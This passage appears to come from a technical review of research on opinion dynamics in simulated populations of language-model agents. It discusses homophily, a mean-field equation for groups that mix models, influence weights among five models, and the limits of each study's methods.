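Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied homophily, the tendency of agents to link to others with the same opinion. Agents converged more easily in debates when homophily was low, while high homophily could preserve separate opinions. The two language models they tested behaved differently on comparable networks. They generated only one network for each level of homophily and ran it ten times, so they did not measure how much results vary between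 networks with the same homophily. The program also moved an agent's opinion one step away whenever the agent rejected an argument, and this rule may itself keep groups apart.

### Groups that mix models

With several base models in one group, both the bias and the imitation strength differ between types of agent. Okawa extends the mean-field equation to this case. If a share w_j of the agents runs on model j, a steady population satisfies

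m = Σ_j w_j tanh(K_j m + h_j).

Okawa argues that such differences round the transition to consensus. In a large population with all-to-all contact, they do so only if the biases don't cancel. When the biases cancel in pairs, the transition can remain sharp, as it does with symmetric random fields. Exact cancellation is unlikely with a few models. The number of models has to be large, and adding more agents of the same types doesn't help. For example, if half the agents have h = 0.2, the other half have h = −0.1, and all have K = 1, the population settles at about 73–27 at any large size.

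Okawa tested the equation on groups of three agents from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek, fitting the parameters only to single-model groups and then predicting how mixed groups would behave. The predictions closely matched the results. As Okawa varied an added bias, the final m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. But averaging opposed biases would also give a narrower range, and three agents are too few to reveal a transition.

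In a second test, Okawa mixed sampling temperatures instead of models and found less bias and better performance in choosing stocks and judging answers. The equation predicts almost no change, because the average imitation strength for agents at temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 is only 0.3% higher than for agents all at 1.5. If the improvement is reliable, it needs another explanation.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which agents influence which. Five agents, one each from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, discussed a fictional person for 20 rounds. A classifier scored how positive each message was, and the researchers fitted each agent's next score as a weighted average of the group's current scores. The weights were very unequal. For DeepSeek's next score, Qwen's current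 score had 76% of the weight, Mistral's had 24% and DeepSeek's own had none. When the prompts also reminded agents of their initial opinions and the fit allowed for this, the weights became 66% on Mistral, 34% on DeepSeek itself and zero on Qwen.

Such a large change suggests that the weights are poorly determined. Each fit without the reminder estimates 20 free weights from 95 scores in a single discussion, and scores that have converged contain little information about who influenced whom. DeepSeek always started as strongly positive and Llama as strongly negative, so the effects of model and starting opinion cannot be separated. He and colleagues acknowledge that other starting positions may give other patterns. Rotating the five opinions among the five models would separate the two effects. Their averaging rule also has no threshold between order and disorder, so a good fit cannot indicate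 a universality class.

El and colleagues ran larger mixed groups, with 32 agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their rule scored 82% at predicting the next round on political statements and 80% on maths problems, and worked about equally well for both models. These scores are for questions not used for fitting, so the rule can predict how such a group will discuss something new. A harder test at this size would be Okawa's procedure, which fits each model in single-model groups and then predicts the mixed group of 64.
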